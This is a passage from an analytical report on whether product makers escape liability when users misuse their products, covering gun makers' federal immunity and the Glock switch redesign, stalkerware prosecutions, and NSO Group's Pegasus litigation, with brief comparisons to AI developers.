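| Case | What happened | Offence the maker relied on | Defect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adames (Illinois, 2009) | Boy of 13 shot a friend | Manslaughter, reckless discharge | Barred |
| Travieso (Arizona, 2021) | Girl of 14 shot someone, no charges | Endangerment, assault | Barred |
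| Gustafson (Pennsylvania, 2025) | Boy of 14 shot a friend | Manslaughter | Barred |
| Johnson (Kansas, 2025) | Driver shot a passenger, no charges | Firing on a public road | Barred |
| Ryan (Massachusetts, 2012) | Man with a felony record shot himself with a stolen gun | Illegal possession | Barred |
| Chavez (California, 2012) | Boy of 3 shot his father in a car | Father's careless storage | Allowed |
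| Heikkila (Colorado, 2022) | Man's pistol went off in a cinema | Illegal carrying | Allowed |

In the first four cases the crime was the shooting itself. In the other three the maker relied on an earlier offence, and it won only in Massachusetts, where the court hardly explained how possessing the gun had caused it to fire. Larry Craig, the senator who sponsored the PLCAA, told the Senate in 2005 that breaking a law on possession would not by itself bar a suit over a defective gun. A new offence of careless storage therefore probably adds little to makers' protection against defect claims, while a new offence of firing a gun in a particular place can add a good deal. New offences have a wider effect on claims that don't concern defects, because any unlawful use of the gun is enough for the immunity to apply.

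New offences add little to gun makers' immunity, however, because deliberately shooting someone and most reckless shooting were already crimes before the PLCAA. Legislatures are still deciding which misuses of AI to make criminal. If a state gave AI developers similar immunity, as some of the AI bills discussed later would, each new offence could bar a class of claims that victims could previously have brought.

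### Whether makers should pay for other people's crimes

Supporters of the act think it is fair. Congress wrote in its findings that gun companies were already heavily regulated, and that imposing liability on a whole industry for harm "solely caused by others" was an abuse of the legal system. In Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues Introduce Bill to Increase Protections for Firearms Industry* (2026), Senator Mike Crapo likewise objects to activists trying to "bankrupt lawful businesses for crimes they did not commit". Even a weak suit costs money to defend, and a company sued by 30 cities at once may have to settle suits it would have won.

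The economic argument for immunity is that liability would lead harmless buyers, such as hunters and people who want to protect their homes, to stop buying guns. That is a good reason not to make gun makers insure the public against crime.

This reason for immunity is much weaker in a case like Adames. The family's complaint was about a disconnect, a $10 part that Beretta knew how to make. A disconnect does almost nothing to stop a murderer, but it does stop a boy who thinks the gun is empty from firing it, so a court could have held Beretta to a duty to include one without making it pay for murders. Congress's statement of purpose refers to harm "solely caused" by misuse, and the Gustafsons argued that this left room for suits in which the design had contributed to the harm. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a statement of purpose can't narrow the clear words of the rule that follows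 it.

Defenders of the act can fairly reply that some exceptions remain. The Kansas Supreme Court said its ruling still allows claims where nobody deliberately pulled the trigger, where the shooting was not an offence, or where the user broke only a rule without criminal penalties. Many owners of Sig Sauer pistols have sued, alleging that their guns fired without a trigger pull, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Missouri allowed a class of them to claim damages together. Makers therefore still have a legal reason to prevent guns from going off when dropped or holstered, but much less reason to design against foreseeable mistakes that are crimes.

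### The law since 2025

The US Supreme Court first interpreted the act in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. Mexico had sued several American gun makers over guns that traffickers carried across the border to drug cartels. It invoked the predicate exception, claiming that the makers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and did too little about it. The court unanimously ruled for the makers, holding that aiding a crime requires taking part in it as something one wants to succeed. The ruling made the exception harder to use against makers that merely fail to act on dealers' illegal sales, but it left open what happens when a state imposes duties on makers directly.

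Several states have done that. A federal appeals court had held in 2008 that New York's general public nuisance law was not "applicable" to gun sales in the sense the act requires. So in 2021 New York passed a law specifically about the gun industry, which requires companies to use reasonable controls to keep guns from being sold or used illegally. The industry's trade group counts 11 states that allow such suits, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits* (2026). The group challenged the New York law, lost on appeal in 2025, and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices declined on June 15, according to Stempel (2026) in *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*. Their refusal leaves the New York law in force but doesn't decide whether such laws are valid elsewhere.

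These laws let a state reduce the immunity as well as enlarge it. A new offence for users can block defect claims, while a new duty for makers can allow claims through the predicate exception. But that exception concerns sales and marketing, so the new suits mainly put pressure on how companies advertise and distribute guns. Families of Sandy Hook victims had used Connecticut's consumer protection law in this way, and in 2022 the insurers of Remington, which made the rifle used at the school, settled for $73 million.

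The Highland Park case in Illinois will test the limits of this immunity. On July 4, 2022, a gunman killed seven people at a parade there with a Smith & Wesson rifle. He pleaded guilty and is serving life in prison. Victims also sued Smith & Wesson, alleging that it marketed the rifle to people especially susceptible to violent advertising and that the gunman had seen its marketing. The trial judge upheld the state's industry law, and the company took the case to the Illinois Appellate Court. In *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, filed for the victims in June, Sen and Rahdert (2026) argue that consumer protection law can support a suit under the predicate exception and that the PLCAA doesn't preempt the industry law. Illinois passed the industry law in 2023, a year after the shooting, so they must also persuade the court that it only restated existing law and that the company could therefore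 have knowingly violated it before it passed.

Other legislators want more immunity. Senator John Cornyn and 15 Republican colleagues introduced a bill in June 2026 to strengthen the PLCAA. A discussion draft of the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026) would preempt state laws that make gun companies liable for criminal misuse. It would allow defect claims only where someone was using the gun lawfully, so even a breach of a minor regulation could defeat a claim. It would also cover guns that users have altered, the problem behind the Glock redesign described in the next section. Kentucky's legislature enacted similar rules in April 2026, passing *An Act relating to firearms liability protections and declaring an emergency* over the governor's veto. Companies can now sue people who bring claims barred by that law, along with their lawyers.

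### What immunity did to sales, design and deaths

It is much easier to show that the act ended lawsuits than that it changed guns. Sales rose, and American makers' output grew from about 3.2 million guns in 2005 to 10.8 million in 2013, according to the federal firearms bureau. But a ban on many semiautomatic rifles had expired in 2004, the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own a gun in 2008, and purchases surged whenever buyers expected new restrictions. These changes make any effect of lower legal risk hard to isolate.

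Gun deaths are no better a guide to the act's effect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 30,694 in 2005 and 48,830 in 2021, and critics of the act sometimes compare such figures. Most of these deaths were suicides and murders, which a magazine disconnect would not have prevented. Accidental gun deaths like Josh Adames's fell from 789 to 549 between those years. By the same before-and-after reasoning, that drop would suggest that immunity made guns safer.

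The plausible effect is also too small to see in national death totals. *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths* (Vernick and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 117 deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee and judged that a magazine disconnect would have prevented 4% of them, a loaded-chamber indicator 20%, and a gun that only authorised users could fire 37%. Four percent of the 789 accidental gun deaths in 2005 is about 32 people, or roughly one in a thousand of all gun deaths that year. Guns also last for decades, so even if makers had fitted a disconnect to every new pistol from 2005, most of the pistols people owned would still have lacked one for years. Saving 32 people a year may well be worth $10 a gun.

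A better test would compare trends in accidental shootings by people who thought a pistol was unloaded, between states that already protected gun makers before 2005 and states that didn't. Around 30 states already had some protection, so the federal act changed less there. Even this comparison would probably miss most of the effect on design, because makers sell the same models nationwide and a maker that fears juries in one state may change its guns everywhere.

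The evidence on design is mixed. From 2007, California required new semiautomatic pistol models to have both a magazine disconnect and a loaded-chamber indicator, although models it had already approved could stay on sale without them. Ruger released a pistol with both features that year, while the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) gave it immunity from most suits over criminal shootings. The PLCAA doesn't stop a state from requiring a safeguard directly, and a maker that wants to sell in a large state may comply.

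The Beretta that injured Marquise Johnson was a much newer model than the one that killed Josh Adames. It still had no magazine disconnect, but its frame was stamped with the warning "FIRES WITHOUT MAGAZINE", much like the one that an expert for the Adames family had said the older pistol needed. Beretta added the warning after the family's suit had failed, perhaps because it could still be sued over some accidents. Lewis had also skimmed a manual that explained the danger before he pulled the trigger.

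## Firearms: a pistol redesigned after years of prosecuting its users

The boys and drivers in the Beretta cases fired by mistake, but people who put switches on Glock pistols misuse them on purpose. A Glock switch is a cheap device about the size of a coin that makes the pistol keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger. The modified pistol can fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Platkin Sues Glock for Design and Sale of Guns* (2024), and the recoil makes it hard to aim, which puts bystanders in more danger. Glock, an Austrian company with an American subsidiary, doesn't make or sell switches.

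Possessing one of these parts was a serious crime long before they became common. Federal law counts the part itself as a machine gun and bans nearly all machine guns made after 1986. The maximum sentence is ten years, according to an explainer in the Alaska Legislature's files.

Police still found more and more conversion devices. They sent 814 to the federal firearms bureau (ATF) between 2012 and 2016, and the bureau counted 5,454 between 2017 and 2021, according to the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys (2024). Everytown (2025), a gun control group that cites the bureau's figures, gives a total of 11,088 for 2019 to 2023, including 5,816 in 2023 alone. The reported 784% rise over those years implies about 660 in 2019.

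Some of that increase may come from police learning what to look for. But gunfire-detecting microphones in Minneapolis, which don't depend on police searches, picked up 154 rounds of automatic fire in 2020, 3,024 in 2022 and 2,595 in 2023, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (2025). In Minneapolis, at least, the misuse itself grew about twentyfold before levelling off.

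Prosecutors did use the law against people with converted Glocks. In June 2022 a federal judge convicted a 25-year-old of possessing a machine gun because his Glock had a switch on it (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas, *Fort Worth Man Convicted of Possessing Machine Gun*, 2022). A 24-year-old in Charlotte was sentenced to 30 months for the same offence (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of North Carolina). A man who killed two people outside a Minneapolis nightclub with a converted Glock was sentenced to more than 69 years.

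These cases don't show how often someone caught with a switch went to prison, and 30 months is far below the maximum. The gun industry's trade group thinks weak enforcement is the real problem. In The Shooting Wire (2026), it accused Connecticut's politicians of making the industry a scapegoat instead of holding criminals accountable. It may be right that more arrests would have helped. The figures show only that the law, as enforced, did not stop switches from spreading.

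### Nineteen months of pressure on Glock

Minnesota says Glock has known about the problem since at least 1988. New Jersey alleges that the ATF asked the company to make its pistols harder to convert, and that Glock replied that it could not and would not.

Chicago sued Glock on March 19, 2024, over the conversion of its pistols into machine guns, and 13 attorneys general then told the company to keep its records on the subject, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Tong to Glock* (2024). In June, New York's legislature passed the first law that expressly required handgun makers to take steps against such conversion, and it let victims sue makers that didn't.

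New Jersey and Minnesota both sued Glock on December 12, 2024. New Jersey relied partly on its 2022 law on the gun industry and asked a court to stop Glock from selling convertible pistols to civilians in the state. Minnesota relied on older, more general laws, including those on consumer fraud, negligence and nuisance, and asked the court to order a new design and take the profits Glock had made illegally. Baltimore and Maryland sued together in February 2025.

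That spring, Glock added an answer to its website discouraging owners from converting their pistols. When the City of Seattle sued Glock and three local dealers in September, it dismissed the answer as lip service in its *Complaint*.

By then Glock's main defense had failed in one court. In August Judge Christian Sande in Minnesota refused to dismiss any part of the state's case. He held that the federal immunity act did not bar the claims, and that the state had sufficiently alleged that Glock knew about illegal conversions and could foresee them. Judges in Chicago and New Jersey let the cases there go ahead in September and October. None of these judges decided that Glock had done anything wrong, but their rulings let the plaintiffs demand internal documents and question Glock's staff under oath.

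On October 10, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1127, which bars dealers from selling semiautomatic pistols that have a Glock-style trigger part and that a switch can easily convert to automatic fire. The law targets the design itself, so the state doesn't have to wait for a shooting or prove that a maker was careless.

Ten days later Lenny Magill, who runs a large independent Glock retailer, announced on YouTube that Glock was about to drop nearly all its pistols. Glock confirmed the news the next day, according to Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols* (2025). It would stop shipping the old models after November 30 and replace them with a "V Series" that looked the same from the outside. News2A's *Glock Symbolic ‘Whipping Boy’ as Coordinated Attacks by Anti-Gunners on Firearms Manufacturers* reported that the gun press counted 49 discontinued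 models and variants.

### Why Glock changed the pistol

Glock's message did not mention switches. It said the new series was meant "to establish a baseline of products while simplifying our processes", as quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Say Goodbye to Glock, Say Hello to Glock V*. This explanation is partly plausible, because Glock had already cut 34 models in April. But a company can shorten its catalogue without changing the inside of its pistols. A company being sued for not making a change also has good reason to keep quiet about making it, especially if it once told the government that the change was impossible.

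Everytown said that if the reports of the redesign were true, it was a victory for its campaign. Everytown has an interest in saying so, since it wrote AB 1127 and represents Chicago, Baltimore and Maryland in court. The Firearm Blog also thought AB 1127 was the most obvious explanation for the redesign.

The Shooting Wire (2025) carried a better argument from another gun publication, whose writer concluded that the cost of the lawsuits had forced Glock to redesign its pistol. The writer reasoned that Glock must have been working on the change for years, since nobody redesigns a 40-year-old pistol in the two weeks after a governor signs a bill. The writer added that Glock had few sales to lose in California, which already allowed only an old generation of its pistols. *Glock Retools* (2025), in the National Rifle Association's magazine America's 1st Freedom, supports the point about California.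 It reports that the V Series fell outside AB 1127 but was still missing from the state's list of approved handguns. The redesign therefore did not let Glock sell the V Series there.

AB 1127 could still have mattered as a warning of what other states would do, since lawmakers in Illinois, Maryland and New York had similar bills pending. The timing also makes it harder to credit the lawsuits with the redesign, because Chicago sued only 19 months before the announcement. If the engineering took longer than that, no lawsuit can have started it, though the suits may have persuaded Glock to finish the work or release it. The Glock Collectors Association guessed in *The GLOCK V Series is Coming* that the company had had a plan for years and saw its opportunity.

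Customers probably didn't ask for the new design. Many gun owners accused Glock of caving in, much as Smith & Wesson's customers had accused that company in 2000. The Shooting Wire pointed out that many existing accessories would no longer fit, and expected several smaller companies to keep selling pistols based on the old design.

Those companies offer a rough comparison. Their customers faced the same criminal law on switches, and AB 1127 covers copies of Glock's design too. But Glock was the company the cities and states had sued, and the one that announced a redesign. This favours the lawsuits as an explanation, although Glock is also far more famous than its imitators, and they stood to gain customers who disliked the V Series.

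Everytown and the gun press want opposite things, yet they agree that pressure on Glock produced the redesign. Their agreement is some evidence, but both have a reason to favor this explanation, since it gives Everytown credit and the gun press a grievance. The best evidence would be the date Glock's engineers started the redesign, which may be in documents the plaintiffs can now demand.

### Did prosecuting users delay the redesign?

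Glock redesigned its pistols after a long period of prosecutions, but that order of events doesn't show that the prosecutions held the redesign back.

The economic channel can't explain much of a delay here. It works only if prosecution reduces misuse, but recoveries rose almost ninefold in four years. Glock was also paying for almost none of the harm before 2024.

The legal channel is more plausible. Switches were a familiar subject in the gun press by 2019, but Chicago's suit, which Everytown calls the first of its kind, came five years later. Federal immunity may well have discouraged earlier suits, but prosecuting users didn't cause any resulting delay, since Glock would have had the same defense if police had never arrested anyone.

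It's harder to rule out that punishing users reduced the political pressure on gun makers. As misuse grew, some states copied the federal ban on switches into their own law, as the Alaska Legislature's explainer describes. This added little, since possession was already a federal crime, and it may have let legislators feel they had dealt with the problem. But to show that these bans delayed laws on makers, one would need to find a state that was otherwise ready to regulate gun design and held back because it had passed a switch ban. Many of the states that copied the ban probably wouldn't have regulated gun makers anyway.

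Prosecution also helped the cases against Glock. New Jersey used the federal recovery figures to argue that the misuse was widespread, and Minnesota's attorney general listed the shooters' sentences when announcing the state's win in August 2025. The attorney general's office says that civil suits complement criminal prosecution and do not replace it, though it has an interest in saying so because it does both. Still, the number of pistols seized made it harder for Glock to call conversion rare or unforeseeable.

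On this evidence, prosecuting users did not prevent the harm. Immunity may have delayed the redesign, but there is little sign that the prosecutions did.

### Whether the new pistols are harder to convert

When Glock announced the V Series, it did not say whether the new pistols would resist switches. Smoking Gun cites a YouTube gun reviewer who said an unnamed contact at the company had called the pistols harder to convert. *Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem* later relayed unconfirmed reports that people had already adapted switches to fit them. Neither Glock nor any public laboratory appears to have published a test.

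Glock may therefore have replaced most of its products and delayed the people who make switches by only a few months. But adapted switches may be rarer or less reliable, in which case the redesign would still help. Recovery figures won't settle this soon because millions of older Glocks remain in circulation. A fall in recoveries in 2026 would be very weak evidence about pistols that had been on sale for a year.

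### The design laws in court

AB 1127 took effect on July 1, 2026. Three other states have passed similar laws.

| State | Effective date in the law | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| California | July 1, 2026 | Judge refused an emergency order on July 9 |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Judge blocked the law on September 30 |
| Maryland | January 1, 2027 | Judge refused to block the law |
| New York | May 31, 2027 | Gun groups sued in August 2026 |

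Gun groups and a dealer challenged AB 1127 under the Second Amendment three days after Newsom signed it. In March 2026, they and the state asked the judge to pause the case because they were in talks that could resolve it, according to their *Joint Motion to Stay Proceedings* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California granted the pause in its *Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay* (2026).

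The US Justice Department then sued California on the day the law took effect (Zimmermann, 2026, *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*). Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani declined to halt the law at once. She thought the department's legal theory was novel and uncertain, though she allowed that its complaint that the law unlawfully restricts access to Glocks might have merit. She also noted that Californians can keep the pistols they have, buy them privately through a dealer, and buy stock that dealers received before 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). These exceptions helped the law survive in July, but they also mean that it will reduce the supply of convertible pistols slowly. The judge set a September 8 hearing on the department's request for an injunction and the state's request to dismiss the case (Civil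 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026, *United States v. State Of California*).

Opponents of these laws repeatedly argue that the user's conduct is already a crime. Alan Gottlieb of the Second Amendment Foundation, which is suing New York, complained in The Post-Journal (2026) that lawmakers "persist in focusing on the handgun and not the criminals". America's 1st Freedom argued that the same reasoning would let a state ban any shotgun that someone could shorten with a hacksaw. AB 1127 doesn't reach shotguns, but the worry about how far the principle extends is fair. Opponents also object to the laws' definition. In their suit against Maryland, they say that the trigger part named in the law stops a Glock from firing when someone drops it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *NRA, Firearms Advocates Sue Maryland Over State’s Glock Ban*. If so, a law written around that part could push makers to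 give up one safeguard to get another.

These arguments did well in Connecticut, where Glock sued alongside the trade group, although it had been selling redesigned pistols for months. In June it was still unclear whether those pistols satisfied the Connecticut law, according to the ammunition seller Target Sports USA (2026). Judge Kari Dooley blocked the law hours before it was due to take effect. The state had compared it to old laws that required makers to prove that guns were safe. Dooley answered that those laws concerned safety at the time of sale, when nobody disputes that Glocks are safe. The danger comes from what a criminal does to the pistol afterwards (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Halts State's Ban on Glock Sales*). This reasoning is another way for a user's crime to protect a maker, even where the immunity act doesn't. It rests on the Second Amendment, so it doesn't directly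 help companies that don't make weapons.

Dooley had treated criminals' role in the harm as a reason to leave the pistol alone. A few days later, however, Judge Richard Bennett in Maryland accepted that the state may restrict excessively dangerous weapons in response to criminal misuse, according to *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now* (Edwards, 2026). He treated convertible pistols as such weapons.

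## Spyware: sellers who say the customer did the spying

Stalkerware is an app that one person installs on another's phone, usually a partner's, to read messages, record calls or track its location without the owner knowing. Glock could say that it never made the switches that turned its pistols into machine guns, but stalkerware sellers have no such excuse, because the app's whole purpose is to watch someone in secret. They instead point to the few lawful reasons for doing that and blame buyers for unlawful uses.

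### What federal wiretap law forbids

In 1968 Congress made both the spying and the selling crimes, each punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 2511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to deliberately intercept someone else's calls or messages, or to get another person to do it. Section 2512, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising*, applies to people who make or sell interception devices while "knowing or having reason to know" that the design makes them "primarily useful" for secret interception. It also covers advertisements that promote using a device for secret interception, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*.

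A seller can break section 2512 even if no buyer is ever taken to court. A buyer's crime doesn't protect the seller from liability either, whereas a shooter's crime often protects a gun maker.

The hard part for prosecutors is proving "primarily useful". The Senate committee that explained the provision in 1968 had in mind devices such as a microphone hidden in a martini olive or a cigarette pack, which have no ordinary use, but monitoring apps have lawful customers. Employers can monitor company phones if their staff agree, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that a parent can consent to recording on a young child's behalf if the parent reasonably believes it is in the child's interest. pcTattletale, a program made in Michigan, was nominally "employee and child-monitoring" software, according to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026).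 Its maker also marketed it as a way to catch a cheating partner, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*.

The statute asks what the design is useful for, so in principle the label on the website shouldn't matter. In practice the seller's advertising is often the easiest evidence of what it expected buyers to do. A careful seller leaves jealous husbands out of its advertisements and makes every buyer promise to get consent. Its app may still hide its icon, but some worried parents want that too. (Apps built to make nude pictures of real people raise a similar question about a product's main use.)

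The law also has gaps. Courts generally treat a message as intercepted only if someone captures it while it is being sent, so an app that copies old texts may fall outside both sections. Signals from tracking devices don't count as communications. In 2008 a federal judge in Ohio held that software alone was not a "device".

The argument that only the buyer does the spying has failed in court at least once. A man in Ohio installed a program called WebWatcher on his wife's computer and read her messages to Javier Luis, a man she had met online. Luis sued the program's maker, Awareness Technologies. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead because Luis had alleged that WebWatcher copied messages to the company's own servers as people sent them. If so, the maker was intercepting messages too. A seller that supplied the program but never handled the data would have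 a better defense, much as a developer that publishes a model's weights is less involved in later misuse than one that runs the model itself.

### Actions against sellers

Federal agents arrested Hammad Akbar, the Pakistani chief executive of the company behind an app called StealthGenie, in Los Angeles in September 2014. According to the indictment, his business plan forecast that most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating. He pleaded guilty that November and paid a $500,000 fine, but served no further time.

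The next actions came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and doesn't have to prove a crime. In October 2019 it settled with Retina-X, whose three apps were MobileSpy, PhoneSheriff and TeenShield. Retina-X had already stopped selling them after a hacker broke into its systems. The order let the company sell such apps again if it got buyers to state a lawful purpose and the apps showed an icon on the phone, which only a parent could remove from a child's phone.

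The icon is a good safeguard because it avoids the argument about what the app is primarily useful for. A visible icon matters little to a parent who has told a teenager about the app, but it makes the app nearly useless to a stalker. In February 2023 New York's attorney general took the same approach with companies run by Patrick Hinchy, which paid $410,000 and agreed to make their apps notify the phone's owner.

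The FTC was harsher with SpyFone in September 2021. It banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business, and ordered them to delete the data and tell people that the app had been on their phones. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to lift the order, and it refused in December 2025.

pcTattletale's founder, Bryan Fleming, pleaded guilty in January 2026. Investigators had started looking at his company and more than 100 other stalkerware sites in June 2021, The Record reported, and they chose him because he worked from inside the United States, according to SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case*. His was the first stalkerware conviction since StealthGenie's. Prosecutors had asked for no prison time and no fine, according to TechCrunch's *Convicted spyware maker Bryan Fleming avoids jail at sentencing* (2026). In April the judge gave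 him time served, a period of supervised release and a $5,000 fine, CyberScoop reported.

The company had closed almost two years earlier, after a hacker defaced its website and published its data in May 2024. The leak covered about 138,000 customer accounts, so the fine works out to less than four cents per account. Fleming and Akbar both pleaded guilty, so neither case produced a ruling on whether an app sold to parents as well as to jealous partners is "primarily useful" for secret interception.

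### Buyers, and what stayed on sale

The nearest thing to a campaign against buyers was in 2005. Prosecutors in San Diego charged Carlos Perez-Melara with selling Loverspy, a program disguised as an electronic greeting card. They said about 1,000 people had bought it and used it against some 2,000 victims. They announced charges against four of the buyers at the same time, and prosecutors in several other cities charged a few more. Perez-Melara fled, and the FBI was still looking for him eight years later. Buyers were prosecuted while the seller escaped, which may happen often when sellers live abroad.

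Nobody seems to have counted buyer prosecutions since then. Federal figures on section 2511 combine stalkerware with other kinds of wiretapping, and local prosecutors can charge a buyer with stalking, harassment or hacking without mentioning the app. Prosecutors appear to have charged few, if any, of StealthGenie's or pcTattletale's customers, though the companies' records would have identified many of them.

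This makes stalkerware a poor test of moral hazard. Punishing buyers can't have taken much pressure off sellers if the state punished so few of them. Sellers argued that buyers were responsible, and they could make that argument whether or not anyone arrested a buyer.

Enforcement against sellers was also too limited to change the market much. The antivirus company Kaspersky found stalkerware on the phones of about 67,500 of its users in 2019, 32,700 in 2021 and 31,000 in 2023. Most of the fall came before the SpyFone ban. Kaspersky thought lockdowns explained part of it, since people stuck at home with a partner have less need to spy by phone. Google also banned advertisements for stalkerware in August 2020 and then tightened its app store rules, but the advertising ban exempted products that let parents monitor children, and sellers knew how to use that exemption. Several stalkerware companies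 closed after hackers exposed them, including pcTattletale, where the hacker did more than the prosecutors to take the product off sale.

### NSO Group's defence

The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments a spyware program called Pegasus. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then read messages and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO says it sells only to vetted agencies that fight crime and terrorism. When clients use Pegasus on journalists or opposition politicians, NSO says the clients chose the targets. In 2024 its spokesperson said the system was "operated solely by our clients" and that NSO's staff could not see what it collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

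WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over the hacking of about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp that year. NSO replied that it had acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity from American courts. The gun act protects a maker when its customer breaks the law, whereas NSO sought protection because nobody could sue its customers. Judge Phyllis Hamilton and the Ninth Circuit appeals court both rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules*.

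In December 2024 Judge Hamilton held NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract. She did so even though her *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes NSO's clients as the people who used the tool to send the infected files. NSO had taken WhatsApp's code apart, built a modified version of the app to carry Pegasus, and redesigned it each time WhatsApp closed a hole, all before any client picked a target. NSO had spent much effort on the question of who used the spyware, but that mattered less than what the company had built.

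NSO also made it harder to find out what had happened. When Hamilton ordered it to hand over Pegasus's source code, it offered only some of the code, to Israeli citizens in Israel. She sanctioned the company and treated its use of WhatsApp's Californian servers as deliberate, which helped to establish that her court could hear the case. Victims who sued NSO had mostly failed to get their cases heard. By then judges had dismissed suits by a resident of St Maarten, by journalists in El Salvador and by Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In each case, the plaintiffs or events had too little connection to the court where the suit was filed.

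### The verdict and the injunction

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. It was the first American jury verdict against a commercial spyware company, according to Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm. In October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. She wrote that courts had not yet seen enough cases of illegal smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", as quoted in Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025).

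The final judgment of $4,447,190 comes to about $3,200 for each phone. An NSO employee testified that European governments had paid a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 phones at a time, so a single contract would have more than covered the judgment. The damages were low partly because they measured WhatsApp's costs. Hamilton kept the jury from hearing who the targets were, and the award does not compensate them.

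The injunction is more serious for NSO than the money. Hamilton's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred the company from reverse-engineering WhatsApp or creating accounts on it, and required it to destroy the code it had taken. NSO had argued that the injunction could "force NSO out of business". The record also included NSO's head of research answering "this is our business" when a lawyer asked whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security.

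But the injunction protects WhatsApp's service and doesn't require NSO to vet or limit its customers, because WhatsApp hadn't asked for that. It also doesn't cover foreign governments. NSO could obey it and still sell Pegasus to the same agencies, as long as it found a way into the phones that didn't use WhatsApp.

NSO appealed, and in December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. In Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), 11 civil society groups backed WhatsApp, and Access Now said they wanted the Ninth Circuit to keep the injunction. In June 2026 WhatsApp told Hamilton that NSO was already violating the injunction. A security engineer at WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, had found 23 new accounts that behaved like earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp wouldn't explain exactly how he recognised them, for fear of teaching spyware companies to hide better. On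 October 16 Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt, saying that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry (Lawfare, *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*). Suing a spyware maker may require a company to expose the defences it is trying to protect.

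### Where NSO's limits on customers came from

NSO says it reviews a government's human rights record before selling, limits use by contract, investigates complaints and cuts off customers who abuse the product. It announced a human rights policy in September 2019, seven weeks before WhatsApp sued it and two years before the United States sanctioned it, so neither event caused the policy. But NSO was already under legal pressure. A friend of Khashoggi had sued it in Israel in December 2018, and WhatsApp had publicly disclosed the attack in May 2019.

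In June 2021 NSO reported that it had disconnected five customers since 2016. This seems hard to reconcile with its claim that it can't see what customers do, but NSO says customers must hand over the system's logs when it investigates. Such an investigation starts only once someone outside has noticed the misuse, and it depends on the suspected customer's records.

On November 4, 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from selling to it without a licence. The department said it did so because NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. The United States was punishing the maker for its customers' conduct, and more seems to have changed afterwards. Within weeks Israel had reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In August 2022 NSO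 replaced its chief executive, laid off about 100 people and said it would concentrate on members of NATO.

The sanctions are a plausible cause of both changes, although that July the Pegasus Project, a group of news organisations, had embarrassed the Israeli government by publishing a long series of abuses. Selling to fewer countries is also a crude limit. The governments of Poland and Hungary, both NATO members, used Pegasus on critics. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that someone used it in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, in Serbia, which isn't a NATO member. The Israeli government has also pushed NSO in the opposite direction from the sanctions. Smalley's *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* (2026) reports that NSO paused its Saudi contract after Khashoggi's murder, and Israeli officials pressed it to start again.

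### Poland prosecutes the users

Governments rarely punish their own officials for using spyware. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that victims in Europe spend years in court while states plead national security. Poland is the exception. Its prosecutors say the previous government watched 578 people with Pegasus between 2017 and 2022. A former national police chief faced charges in the inquiry in November 2026, according to *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny policji z zarzutami* (Wirtualna Polska, 2026), and prosecutors had charged nine people by December 1.

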